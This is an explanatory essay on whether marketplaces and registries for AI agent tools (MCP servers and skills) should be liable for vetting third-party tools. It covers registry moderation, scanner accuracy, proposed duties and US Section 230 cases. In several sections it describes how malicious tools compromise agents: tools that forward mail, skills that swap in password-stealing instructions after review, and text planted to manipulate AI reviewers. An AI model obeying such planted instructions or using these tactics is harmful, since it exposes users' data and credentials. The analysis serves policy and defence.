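# Should marketplaces and registries for AI agent tools be liable for vetting third-party tools?

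## Who hosts agent tools, and what each host checks

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions in other systems, such as reading mail, editing files or running small programs. It does much of this through agent tools, which are add-ons that connect it to those systems. Some tools come from the company that makes the agent. Many others come from developers the user doesn't know, and users find them through registries, catalogs and stores. A tool that acts with its user's permissions can use them to do harm, so it matters what the operators of these services check before they list one. It is an open question of law and policy whether operators should owe users a duty to check tools, and pay when a harmful one gets through.

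Most agent tools are either MCP servers or skills. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. Stores often bundle the two and call the bundle a plug-in.

### The invoice skill

*If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties* (Bouzoukas, 2026) describes an office accident that is a useful running example. A small finance team uses an agent to sort invoice emails, extract the totals and save the attachments to a shared drive. Someone installs a third-party skill that promises to reconcile invoices automatically. It asks for broad access to mail and files, which looks reasonable for the job, and for a week everything seems fine. Then a supplier calls to say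 that the automation has forwarded a confidential attachment outside the company. Nobody can show which add-on ran or what it sent, and the marketplace cannot confirm who published the skill or whether it changed after installation.

The scenario is invented, but similar cases have occurred. Docker (2025), a company that makes software for packaging and running programs, describes postmark-mcp, an impostor MCP server in which one added line copied outgoing emails to an attacker. In February 2026, security researchers also found hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub, an open marketplace. Bouzoukas does not say whether the invoice skill was malicious or only badly designed. The difference matters because some hosts remove malicious tools but knowingly keep defective ones.

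The accident involves five parties besides the supplier who made the phone call. The tool author wrote the skill. The tool host runs the registry, catalog or store that listed it. The agent maker supplied the agent, the employer runs the finance team, and the user is the employee who clicked "install". One company can fill two of these roles, as Anthropic and OpenAI do by both making agents and hosting tools for them. The supplier may also have lost something, and never agreed to anyone's terms of service.

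Whether a host vets tools, whether it has a legal duty to vet them, and whether it must pay when vetting fails are separate questions. A host may vet every submission for commercial reasons although no law requires it. It may also have a duty to vet and still owe no damages. Under negligence law, which covers carelessness, the injured party has to show that the host owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm. A host that reviewed the invoice skill with reasonable care but missed a well-hidden fault would therefore not be liable. Neither would a host that never reviewed it, if a reasonable review would have found nothing. Under strict liability, the host would have to pay for the leaked attachment however thorough its review had been.

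### The official MCP Registry

The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry is the most widely shared list of MCP servers and, by design, among the least checked. The Model Context Protocol (2025) project opened it on 8 September 2025, with backing from Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and PulseMCP, a directory of MCP servers. According to the project's documentation, each entry consists of metadata: a name, a description, a pointer to the server's location, and instructions for running it. The code itself is kept elsewhere, either in a public package registry such as npm or PyPI or on the tool author's own machines.

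The Registry's operators verify that publishers control the names they use. Each server's name is tied to a GitHub account or a web domain, and only someone who controls that account or domain can publish under it. For packaged servers, the author must also put a matching label in the package, according to GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers*. These checks stop a stranger from publishing under a bank's domain, but they would not have stopped the invoice tool's author from registering a plausible domain and publishing under that.

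The maintainers remove very few servers after listing them. Their Model Context Protocol moderation policy covers illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work at all, and they warn that users "should assume minimal-to-no moderation" even within those categories. The policy explicitly excludes buggy servers and servers with security vulnerabilities. An invoice server that leaked attachments through sloppy design would therefore stay listed, although one built to steal them would qualify for removal once somebody reported it.

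The Model Context Protocol (2025) project offers the Registry "as is" under terms of use that took effect on 2 September 2025 and are governed by California law. It gives no guarantee of safety, disclaims responsibility for any listed server, and urges users to evaluate each one before relying on it. Few finance teams will read that advice, because the project intends the Registry's data mainly for other catalogs and tells makers of agent software not to use the Registry directly.

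The MCP Registry's design is partly a matter of money and staff. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Design Principles* commits the maintainers to avoiding features that need constant human moderation and to staying neutral among vendors, which they take to rule out ranking and quality judgments. Another reason is the division of labour with package registries. *MCP Community Begins Work on Official MCP Metaregistry* (Gooding, 2025) reports that Tadas Antanavicius of PulseMCP, who led the early effort, told the community in May 2025 that the project would begin by "delegating source-code level concerns to package registries" and put off code scanning until after the first version. The founders also did not want to displace the catalogs that companies and volunteers had already built.

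The project's members were not entirely sure of this reasoning. In a public exchange titled *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, an engineer who works on Microsoft's NuGet package registry and Visual Studio marketplace worried that a slow downstream catalog could keep listing a bad server after the Registry had dropped it. He pointed out that trustworthiness is one of the main things a public registry offers. A project member argued that because the Registry hosts no code, services such as npm and PyPI are responsible for pulling malicious code, but called this thought "perhaps naive / insufficient" and added that the project had no long-term operational staffing.

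Downstream catalogs are meant to do the checking. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* describes marketplaces that copy the Registry's data about once an hour and add user ratings and security scans. Its sample record includes the date of the last scan and the number of vulnerabilities found. Catalogs are not required to do any of this. When the maintainers take a server down, they normally mark it "deleted" and leave its metadata readable, so each catalog must notice the mark and act on it. Remote servers, which run on their author's own machines, have no package for npm or PyPI to scan, so the downstream catalog is the only planned check on their code, and it may be unable to see that code either.

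The Registry remains in preview more than a year after launch. Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* still warns that data resets may occur, and the roadmap that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project updated on 16 November sets no date for a general release. Preview status may excuse some roughness, but in Model Context Protocol's *Ecosystem Vision* the maintainers liken the Registry to "an app store for MCP servers", and people expect an app store to have checked its apps.

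### Curated catalogs: Docker, GitHub and Microsoft

Docker's MCP Catalog, a downstream catalog still in beta, lists more than 300 servers. Docker builds and digitally signs every server that runs on the user's own computer. Each of these runs in a container, which limits what the program can access on the machine.

Since December 2025 Docker has also tied each server it builds to one exact revision of the source code. The revision is identified by a cryptographic fingerprint, so nobody can swap in different code after an audit. Every night an automated job looks for newer revisions and proposes them as updates. Two AI coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, then read the changes and write a risk report. A critical finding blocks the update, high and medium findings raise a warning, and people make the final decision. Hostile code can contain text meant to manipulate the AI reviewers,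 so Docker runs them without direct internet access or passwords. As of that December, Docker reported that the reviews had found nothing malicious but had turned up several logic errors with security consequences, a type of defect that the official Registry leaves in place.

Even Docker's checks have limits. Docker hopes to let most updates through without human review once it has tuned the system. It cannot fix remote servers' code to a revision or put it in a container, because those servers run on their providers' infrastructure. And a container would not have protected the finance team, because the invoice tool needs access to mail to work and can misuse that access from inside the container.

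GitHub (2025), the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, opened its own MCP registry in the same month as the official one, with a hand-picked set of servers from partners and open-source projects. Its launch post promised developers "tools they can trust", and the registry sorted servers by popularity and offered one-click installation in Microsoft's VS Code editor. A tool author posting as Wolfe-Jam (2025) spent months asking GitHub for its admission criteria. By May 2026 the page still showed about 97 servers. A GitHub employee eventually replied that staff admit each new server by hand, but that later versions should be added automatically from the official Registry. He did not feel able to speak for the criteria. If those later versions get no further checks, GitHub's selection covers only the version its staff saw, and an author who later turns malicious can publish updates through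 a registry that does not scan code.

Microsoft is stricter with ordinary VS Code extensions, which are add-ons for a text editor and not agent tools as such. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026), Microsoft scans every extension for malware, signs it on publication and uninstalls blocked extensions from users' machines, all free of charge. The finance team would have wanted the ability to uninstall most on the day the supplier called.

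### Anthropic's directory

Anthropic started the protocol and helps maintain the permissive Registry, yet it runs a much stricter directory for users of Claude. Anthropic promises "both initial and ongoing reviews" of the servers, skills and plug-ins it lists, according to its Software Directory Policy. Tool authors must supply a test account with sample data, at least three working examples and verified contact details. Tools may not contain hidden or encoded instructions, collect data they do not need, or fetch new behavioural instructions from outside after approval. Anthropic also bans tools that move money unless it permits them in writing, so a listed skill could reconcile invoices but would need that permission to pay them.

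An invoice skill that secretly forwarded attachments would break several of these rules. Under the directory terms, however, Anthropic "is not obligated to monitor" listed software. It may remove any tool at any time and can require the tool author to cover claims that arise from it. Because those terms are a contract with tool authors, they do not by themselves settle what Anthropic owes a user who read the policy page and believed its promise of continuing review.

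Malware scanning is a separate service. Novaknown reported in November 2026 that Anthropic checks add-ons for malicious code only for customers on its Enterprise plan, which has a 20-seat minimum, while selling the same add-on marketplace to teams as small as two. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* confirms the restriction. When someone in an Enterprise organization uploads or edits a third-party skill, Claude reads the contents and returns a pass, a warning or a fail, usually within two minutes. A fail blocks the skill unless an administrator overrides it. The scan does not cover MCP servers or skills that were present before the organization turned scanning on. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* adds that skills uploaded through its API are not scanned either.

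Novaknown slightly overstates the problem when it writes that nobody else's add-ons get checked. The scanner examines what people bring into their own organization. Separately, the directory policy promises a review of listed software whatever plan the user pays for, though it does not specify a malware scan. The complaint still holds for a ten-person finance firm that downloads the invoice skill from some website and uploads it to Claude. Novaknown notes that the firm's administrators can see the names of skills their staff have made but not the files, and have no audit log. Paying for Enterprise would help only if the skill was malicious, since Anthropic warns that the scan will not catch a skill that misbehaves unintentionally.

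### OpenAI's directory

OpenAI has hosted outside tools for longer than any of these. It added plug-ins to ChatGPT in 2023 and moved on to the GPT Store, a catalog of customised versions of ChatGPT, in 2024. On 17 December 2025 it began to accept apps, which went through automated and manual checks, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI opens ChatGPT to third party apps after review process*. It now lists "plugins", which can contain MCP servers, skills or both, in a directory that ChatGPT shares with Codex.

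A tool author first proves their identity or their link to the business they publish for. They then upload the package, fix any problems the automated checks flag, and submit it for review. On the form in OpenAI's *Submit plugins*, they provide test cases and confirm compliance with policy. A server that needs a login must come with a working demo account. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require tool descriptions to match what the tools do, bar plugins from requesting passwords or more data than the task needs, and subject skills to automatic scanning. Authors must expose each operation separately so that a reviewer can see it, instead of putting several behind one general-purpose command.

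Checks are lighter after approval. Developers must submit a new upload to change a skill, but OpenAI detects changes to an MCP server automatically and lets eligible ones go live once they pass automated checks. An invoice server could therefore behave well during review and start forwarding attachments a month later, with only automated checks to stop it. Holding every update for human review would delay the many updates that fix security holes.

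Besides listing plug-ins, OpenAI may promote the ones users like by giving them better placement or having ChatGPT suggest them unprompted. In its guidelines, it describes its users as people who come "expecting experiences that are safe, useful, and respectful of their privacy".

### The argument for liability

The case for making hosts answerable usually arrives in pieces. Bouzoukas, for one, argues for a set of minimum duties on marketplaces and says little about who should pay damages. Put together, the pieces make roughly this argument, which is a reconstruction and not any one writer's:

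1. Tool hosts can prevent much of the harm at tolerable cost.
2. Hosts do more than publish what others have written, and users rely on their selection.
3. Victims often cannot reach the tool author.
4. Liability would improve vetting, and would not merely close the open registries.

Hosts should owe users a duty of care to vet the tools they list, and should be liable when they list a harmful tool because they breached that duty.

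The conclusion is about negligence. The premise about preventable harm doesn't justify strict liability, which holds a host liable even if it did everything a reasonable host could do.

The premises do not hold equally for every host. Docker uses AI agents and a human check to review changes to a few hundred servers, but it expects the number of MCP servers to reach the tens of thousands, and its method may cost too much at that scale. Reliance is easiest to show where the host invites it, as OpenAI and GitHub do, and hardest at the official Registry, which disclaims nearly everything. The words "more than publish" also matter legally, because a US law, Section 230, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that others provide.

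A tool author's GitHub account may not be traceable to a real person, whereas OpenAI knows whom it has verified. Even a known author may have no money, which weakens Anthropic's right to recover its losses from authors as much as the finance team's prospects in court.

The premise about the effects of liability is the most speculative of the four. A registry without long-term staff cannot hire reviewers in response to lawsuits unless someone pays for them, and its cheapest option would be to shut down. The servers would still be on npm and GitHub, but there would be one fewer place to report them. However, the official Registry's backers include Microsoft and Anthropic, which could pay for reviewers if they had a reason to.

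## What vetting catches, what it misses and what could be required

The argument for liability assumes that tool hosts can prevent much of the harm at tolerable cost. Since 2025, security researchers have examined tens of thousands of listings and found that hosts have not run some inexpensive checks. But none of the scanners that researchers have tested reliably separates a malicious tool from a legitimate one that needs the same access.

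### What researchers found in the registries

*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) covers 67,057 MCP servers collected from six registries in the summer of 2025, shortly before the official Registry opened. Four of the six were directories of links, and nearly everything they listed was stored on GitHub. In these four, 1,379 links were dead because the tool author had deleted the server. In 212 of these cases the author's GitHub account was gone too, so a stranger could register the old account name and put different code at the listed address. Another 304 listings pointed to accounts whose owners had renamed them, which leaves the old names open to the same takeover. One directory, mcp.so, also displayed sample configurations that tool authors had submitted. Li and Gao checked 5,659 of these and found nine GitHub access tokens, which work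 like passwords. Five were still valid.

These figures count openings for attack, and the 516 listings open to hijacking make up only about 1% of the four directories. Li and Gao's code scanner also flagged 833 servers with exploitable flaws and 18 with suspicious descriptions, though most of the 18 were demonstrations. The study supports the case for liability mainly because the registries could have found the same problems so easily. One automated web request exposes a dead link, and existing software searches text for access tokens. The researchers reported the leaked tokens to mcp.so and got no reply, although a later check turned up only one token, which had expired.

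Actual attacks have come through ClawHub, a marketplace of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became hugely popular in early 2026. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi judged 341 of them, about 12%, to be malicious. By 16 February, ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones, about 8%. Koi has an interest in reporting large numbers because it sells software that screens add-ons, but it published the names of the original 341, so others could check them.

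Most of these attacks were crude. A single campaign accounted for 335 of the 341 skills and used nearly identical tactics throughout. The instructions told the user to install a supposed prerequisite, which was really a program for stealing passwords and files. Seventeen of the skills posed as tools for Gmail and other Google office software, much as the invoice skill might have. The attackers listed the same lures repeatedly under names with random endings. A reviewer who recognised one could have found most of the others. Two further skills would have been harder to spot, because they did what they advertised and hid a backdoor deep in the working code.

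A count from outside the security industry gives a milder picture of the official MCP Registry. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026), of Texas Tech University, took a snapshot of the Registry's 21,643 servers in August 2026 and scanned the source code of 14,353. About 11% had at least one serious finding. After checking a sample by hand and correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimated the true figure at roughly 7.6%. Most of these servers were open to the network without proper access controls, through carelessness rather than malice, and the Registry's policy leaves such servers listed. The scanner found no overt case of hidden instructions in a tool's description, an attack often shown in security demonstrations.

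### Why scanners disagree

By the end of May 2026, ClawHub was running three scanners on its skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the scanners' results on 67,453 skills. VirusTotal combines results from about seventy antivirus engines and web-reputation services, and is best at recognising known malware in bundled files. A static analyser searches code and text for risky patterns, such as exposed passwords or commands that delete files. SkillSpector, made by NVIDIA, uses fixed rules and a language model to assess what a skill's instructions would have an agent do, and whether the skill requests more power than its purpose needs.

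At least one scanner flagged just over half of the skills, but all three flagged only 0.69% of the total. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by one scanner alone. Koc and colleagues attribute this to each scanner looking at something different. Among the 206 skills that ClawHub itself judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 73% and SkillSpector 7%. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they have a stake in this generous interpretation. Specialisation is probably not the whole explanation, because scanners built for the same job also disagree. In *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026), three vulnerability scanners examined ordinary packaged software, and only 2.7% of the distinct problems were reported by all three.

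ClawHub's verdicts cannot show which scanner was right, because an OpenAI model produced nearly all of them with the three scanners' results as input. Comparing a scanner with the verdicts is therefore partly circular, and Koc and colleagues warn against treating the verdicts as ground truth.

For *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), two annotators with experience in software security read 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their differences over which ones needed human review. When the results are weighted to represent the 276 skills from which the sample came, the scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that needed review. About 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged still needed it. A skill could need review because it handled private data carelessly, even if it wasn't malicious. The pool was small because it included only skills whose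 files the researchers could match exactly to an archived copy, so the rates may not hold for the whole marketplace.

Vetting is hard because legitimate and malicious tools can behave the same way. An honest email summariser has to read mail and send the result somewhere, and so does a tool built to steal mail. Koc and colleagues report that SkillSpector warned about data leaving the user's system for 1,196 skills with a clean verdict and 996 that ClawHub marked suspicious. A scanner can establish that the invoice skill reads mail and transmits files, but this doesn't show that the skill is malicious, because the finance team wanted a tool that did both.

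### What false alarms cost a large host

Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, assembled 64,611 distinct MCP servers and tested the scanners that people use on them. The scanners rated 96.89% of the servers risky. At that rate, a host with 50,000 listings that blocked every flagged server would have about 1,550 left. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. Different scanners also gave inconsistent results, so the researchers judged the signals unreliable. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, report a similar problem from a sweep of more than 19,000 MCP code repositories for the security company TrendAI. Only 4.1% of the flaws that AI identified were exploitable.

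Even a much better scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious tools are rare. Suppose a host lists 50,000 tools and 1%, or 500, are malicious. That rate lies between the 0.3% in ClawHub's verdicts in May and Koi's 8% in February. Suppose also that the scanners perform as they did when compared with Xiong and Zhang's annotators.

| Scanner | Malicious tools caught | Malicious tools missed | Harmless tools flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
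|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 305 | 195 | 9,270 | 3% |
| Static analysis | 108 | 392 | 2,290 | 5% |
| VirusTotal | 126 | 374 | 7,650 | 2% |

In Xiong and Zhang's pool, two-thirds of the language-model scanner's flags were correct because more than a third of the skills needed review. If 1% of skills were malicious, only about one in thirty of the same scanner's flags would be correct. The table is only an illustration, since a skill can need review without being malicious. VirusTotal probably catches more known malware than these rates suggest, and newer models may assess skills better than the ones ClawHub used.

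Combining the scanners doesn't solve the problem. If ClawHub had blocked only the skills that all three flagged, it would have blocked 468, including at most 14 of the 206 it considered malicious, because SkillSpector flagged only 14 of those 206. If it had blocked every skill that any scanner flagged, it would have removed more than half the marketplace.

A host can instead have people review the flags. At fifteen minutes each, the language-model scanner's 9,575 flags would take about 2,400 hours, somewhat more than one person's working year. Finding a backdoor hidden in working code would probably take longer than fifteen minutes. ClawHub also grew by about 350 listings a day between March and June 2026. If the scanner flagged the same share of these, checking the flagged ones would take about three full-time reviewers, not counting updates. OpenAI or Microsoft could easily afford this,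 but a registry with no permanent staff could not.

### Tools that change after review

A tool can change after it passes review. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers in the official Registry that had more than one version. About 41% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers, and 370 had moved their remote service to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the Registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover, and the protocol does not notify people who have already installed the server. Among servers that changed, the median first change came on the day of the first release. The Registry does not record the definitions that tell an agent what each tool does, so Kraishan could not count changes to those.

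Attackers have exploited this gap. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign that Zenity Labs, part of a security vendor, uncovered in August 2026 on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. The attackers copied existing skills under similar names, waited for people to install the harmless copies, then added instructions to steal passwords and access keys. One family of skills had more than 1.7 million installs, including repeat installs by the same user. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified, but people who had already installed them had to delete their copies themselves. In an earlier test, in June 2026, a skill passed review before its makers changed its remote content.

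Under negligence law, a host that checks a tool only at entry would struggle to show reasonable care, because it is well known that tools can become harmful when they are changed later. Yet a court could not sensibly treat every harmful tool that gets through as proof of carelessness, when the best scanner in Xiong and Zhang's test missed 39% of what human reviewers would have stopped. A workable standard would ask whether the host ran the inexpensive checks, repeated them when the tool changed, and acted quickly on reports. The evidence therefore supports a weaker form of the premise about preventable harm, which is that hosts can stop many crude attacks and shorten the others.

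### Proposed duties for hosts

Bouzoukas proposes six minimum duties for any marketplace that distributes agent tools:

1. Verify who wrote each tool, track its versions and detect changes.
2. State in plain language what the tool can access and do, and by default grant only the permissions it needs.
3. Restrict risky actions by default, so that a tool cannot make many high-impact changes in quick succession.
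4. Give users a readable history of what ran, what access it had and what it changed.
5. Keep a working "kill switch" that stops a tool, or withdraws one of its permissions, on machines where it is already installed.
6. Remove abusive tools within a stated time and notify the affected users.

Marketplaces would also publish two figures. The first, coverage, is the percentage of tools with a verified author and clear access disclosures. The second, response, is the typical time a marketplace takes to stop a tool from running and to remove it after someone finds it malicious. Because marketplaces could manipulate both figures, Bouzoukas wants them to keep logs that an independent reviewer can sample.

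None of the six duties requires a host to scan code. Bouzoukas wants fast containment and clear evidence, which fits what researchers have found about scanners. Even if a marketplace can't promise to recognise a bad invoice skill, it can promise to switch it off on the day the supplier calls and show the finance team what the skill sent. But activity histories and kill switches need some control over the running agent. OpenAI and Anthropic have that control where they make both the agent and the directory. The official MCP Registry only supplies metadata, so it could verify authors and send warnings but could not stop a program running on somebody's laptop.

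Kraishan's proposals fit such a registry better. The registry would record each version of a tool's definitions and publish machine-readable differences between versions. If a server moved to a new host, users would have to consent again before their agents connected to it. These measures would give users and downstream catalogs a chance to notice a malicious change, but would not identify one themselves.

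Governments already have a template in the United Kingdom's voluntary code of practice for app store operators and app developers, issued in December 2022. Under the code, store operators should vet apps against published security and privacy requirements, give people a way to report malicious apps, and remove an app within 48 hours of confirming that it is malicious. The code was written for ordinary apps, and breaking it does not in itself entitle a user to damages. A court could still use a code of this kind as evidence of what a reasonable host would have done, and the 48-hour limit is far easier to apply than a general instruction to be careful.

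*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), addresses damages more directly. It summarises discussions among more than twenty lawyers, academics, officials and company representatives, including people from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and suggests dividing responsibility according to each party's control, access to information and proximity to end users. A tool host controls which tools it lists and removes, but not how authors write them. It also sees submissions and complaints that no single user can see. Hosts differ more in their proximity to users. OpenAI's directory serves ChatGPT users directly, while the official Registry mainly feeds other catalogs.

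An annex to the paper includes harmful apps on a platform among the errors a platform provider might make. This is weak support for host liability because the annex is a working document, not the group's final position, and it covers platforms for building agents, which only partly resemble tool marketplaces.

The group disagreed about strict liability for agents. Supporters pointed out that victims could get compensation without tracing a fault through several companies' opaque systems, and that firms would have a reason to build better safeguards. Critics worried that open-ended liability would keep firms out of the market, that users would grow careless, and that careful firms would fare no better than careless ones. The last worry seems overstated for tool hosts, since a host that vets well would list fewer harmful tools and so pay less often. Open-ended liability is a more serious problem,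 because a skill family with 1.7 million installs could produce claims far beyond what a small host could pay or insure.

IMDA also lists compromises, including caps on damages, strict liability only for high-risk uses or consumer cases, and legal presumptions that shift the burden of proof. A presumption would work well with Bouzoukas's logs. If a host could have kept records but cannot show which tool ran, a court could presume that the host's tool did. The finance team, which doesn't know which add-on forwarded the attachment, might gain more from that rule than from a stricter vetting standard.

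### Objections to mandatory vetting

A uniform duty to review every flag would favour the largest hosts, because a large company can easily pay three full-time reviewers and a volunteer project cannot. Duties that software can mostly carry out, such as checking links and notifying users of a removal, avoid much of this problem.

Bouzoukas concedes that minimum standards can become a barrier to entry if compliance turns into a proprietary certification badge. But he argues that smaller marketplaces can implement the six duties and that outsiders can verify them without special access. This is plausible for verified authors and access disclosures, but less plausible for kill switches and activity histories, because an independent marketplace would need cooperation from the agent maker, which may run a competing store.

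Vetting can also give users false assurance, because people who see that a tool has passed may stop checking it themselves. Few seem to check now. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of ClawHub listings had neither a star nor a comment, while 85% of the skills they could read showed signs of privileged abilities such as running commands or using the network. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and its security findings, so popularity is a poor substitute for review. Xiong and Zhang would have registries show which scanner examined which version, and mark unresolved cases as unresolved, instead of displaying a single badge. That would be more accurate but harder to read. A busy finance team will probably look for the badge anyway, and a host that displays one gives the team a reason to rely on it.

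## Whether United States law treats a host as a publisher or a seller

The argument for liability also assumes that tool hosts do more than publish what others have written. In the United States, this point can decide a case before the court considers whether the host was careful. A court that sees the host as a publisher of other people's software will usually dismiss the claim under Section 230. If it sees the host as a seller, product liability law may apply, in some states without proof of carelessness. No American court appears to have decided this question for agent tools, so the closest guides are lawsuits against app stores and Amazon.

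### How Section 230 works

Section 230 protects a company from a claim when three conditions hold. The company must provide or use an "interactive computer service", which covers almost any website. The claim must treat the company as the publisher or speaker of information, and that information must have come from someone else. App stores easily meet the first and last conditions, so the parties usually dispute whether the claim treats the store as a publisher. Many of these cases reach the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for western states including California, where Apple, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

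The Ninth Circuit asks where the legal duty comes from. Judge Edward Davila explains the rule in the Northern District of California's *In re Google Play Store Simulated Casino-Style Games Litigation* (2025), using *Barnes v. Yahoo*, a 2009 case about offensive profiles that Yahoo had allegedly promised to take down. The victim could sue Yahoo over the broken promise, because the promise created the duty, but not for removing the profiles carelessly, because removing content is a publisher's job. By the same reasoning, a host that volunteers to vet skills and does it badly has a defence to negligence, but it may be liable for breaking a clear promise to vet.

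In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit also asked what the duty would require the company to do. Section 230 bars the claim if the company could comply only by monitoring other people's content. Davila reads the two questions as alternatives, so a claim fails if the duty either comes from publishing or requires monitoring. He also notes an apparent contradiction, since Yahoo could hardly have kept its promise without monitoring profiles. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, argues in *In re: Casino-Style Games Litigation* that Section 230 applies only when both conditions are met. The disagreement matters for tool hosts because vetting is a form of monitoring. On Davila's reading, a claim based on a general duty to vet would fail wherever the duty came from, unless the host had promised to vet.

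### The fake wallet in Apple's store

The lawsuit most like the invoice case concerned Toast Plus, an app that posed as a cryptocurrency wallet. Users alleged that the app sent their account details to hackers, according to Orrick's *District Court says tech company not liable for app in crypto theft* (2022). Hadona Diep, who lost about $5,000, and Ryumei Nagao, who lost about $500,000, sued Apple for distributing the app while describing its App Store as safe and trusted.

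In *Diep v. Apple, Inc* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the negligence claim and of claims under computer-crime and wiretapping laws. Each claim blamed Apple for approving Toast Plus, failing to monitor it or leaving it in the store, and the court considered all of these to be publishing. It also dismissed claims that Apple had broken state laws requiring reasonable data security, because the plaintiffs had not described an injury independent of Apple's role in monitoring or publishing apps. But it left open whether a security duty always requires a company to monitor content.

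Neither Section 230 nor Apple's terms of service barred three consumer-protection claims over Apple's own statements about its store and review process. The judges accepted that such terms can limit liability for negligence, breach of contract and some wrongs by third parties, but wrote that "Apple cannot disclaim liability for its own false, misleading, or fraudulent statements". The plaintiffs had not yet explained why the statements would mislead a reasonable consumer or how they themselves had relied on them. The judges let them amend those claims and took no view of the merits. The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts.

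If other courts follow *Diep*, a host can reduce its risk of lawsuits by promising less. If two hosts run identical checks and both miss the same malicious skill, Section 230 protects both from a claim that they checked badly, but only the host that advertised its checks has made a statement that users can sue over. The official MCP Registry, which tells users to expect almost no moderation, is therefore less exposed to such lawsuits than GitHub, which promised "tools they can trust". A host can also protect itself by making its promises accurate, so the rule does not penalize vetting itself, but it does discourage hosts from telling users about checks that would help them choose between stores.

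Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, criticises the ruling from the companies' side in *Ninth Circuit Does More Ninth Circuit Things in its Latest Section 230 Ruling*. He warns that plaintiffs can always find some statement on a website to call untrue. Because a company cannot prove the statement true at the start of a case, the plaintiffs get access to its internal documents, and Section 230 loses much of its value. This is a real danger with vague words such as "safe", but the objection is weaker when the claim is about a specific promise, such as Anthropic's promise of continuing review, because a court can find out whether the reviews took place.

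Goldman also finds that the judges erred in Apple's favour by using Section 230 to dismiss claims under the federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act and similar state laws, even though Section 230 expressly exempts those laws. If a skill forwarded a finance team's mail, the team might therefore bring a wiretapping claim against the host that Section 230 should not block. The team would still have to show that the host itself broke the wiretapping law, which would be difficult if the host had only listed the skill.

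In September 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over cryptocurrency scam apps on Google Play, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The plaintiffs alleged that Google had falsely advertised the store as safe. The judge held that Section 230 barred the claims but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. This ruling is hard to reconcile with *Diep*. As Goldman notes, courts already disagree about whether Section 230 covers a company's own marketing when other people's content makes it untrue. A host that advertises that it reviews tools therefore cannot be sure which approach a judge will take.

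### App review as a standard of care

Apple and Google review apps before listing them, and their practice would be an obvious model if Congress or the courts imposed a duty of care on tool hosts. American courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that few of their competitors carried. A court could likewise expect a tool host to scan skills even if most hosts did not.

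*Diep* does not settle how good a review must be. Toast Plus passed Apple's review, but Section 230 barred the negligence claim before any court decided whether a careful reviewer would have caught the app. Apple also controls the phone's operating system and earns a commission on sales, advantages that many tool hosts lack. The official MCP Registry, for example, controls no devices and sells nothing. Apple's app review would be a fair benchmark for OpenAI's directory but too demanding for an index run by volunteers.

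Some duties might avoid Section 230 because a host could fulfil them without inspecting tools. The *Diep* judges cite *Doe v. Internet Brands*, a 2016 case in which the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim that a modelling website had failed to warn users about rapists it knew were targeting them. The warning would not have required the site to remove or edit anything. A duty to notify people who installed a skill that the host knows is malicious looks similar. Of the duties Bouzoukas proposes, notifying users and verifying authors seem more likely to survive Section 230 than reviewing code.

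### Does taking payment make a store more than a publisher?

The casino-app cases test whether a store loses its protection when it processes payments. The apps imitate slot machines and sell virtual chips that players cannot cash out. Players sued Apple, Google and Meta, which processed the purchases and kept 30%. One player estimated that he had spent $220,000. The players argue that the games are illegal gambling in their states and that the companies broke the law by processing the payments.

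In September 2025, Judge Davila refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. "Payment processing is not an act of publishing," he wrote, comparing it to hiring workers or paying taxes. The same legal duty would apply to PayPal or Stripe, which publish nothing. He also held that the companies could comply without monitoring apps, because they could let outside firms take the payments, even if this cost them billions of dollars. He recognised that another court might disagree and sent the question to the Ninth Circuit.

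Apple (2026) argues on appeal that Davila has merely given publishing another name, since book publishers also collect the customer's money, keep a share and pay the author the rest. It also argues that because its conduct is the same whether it sells casino chips or a newspaper subscription, any liability must depend on the content. Apple says that to comply, it would have to inspect millions of apps and apply the laws of fifty states. In its own brief, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, makes the related argument that helping creators get paid is part of publishing their apps (CCIA, 2026).

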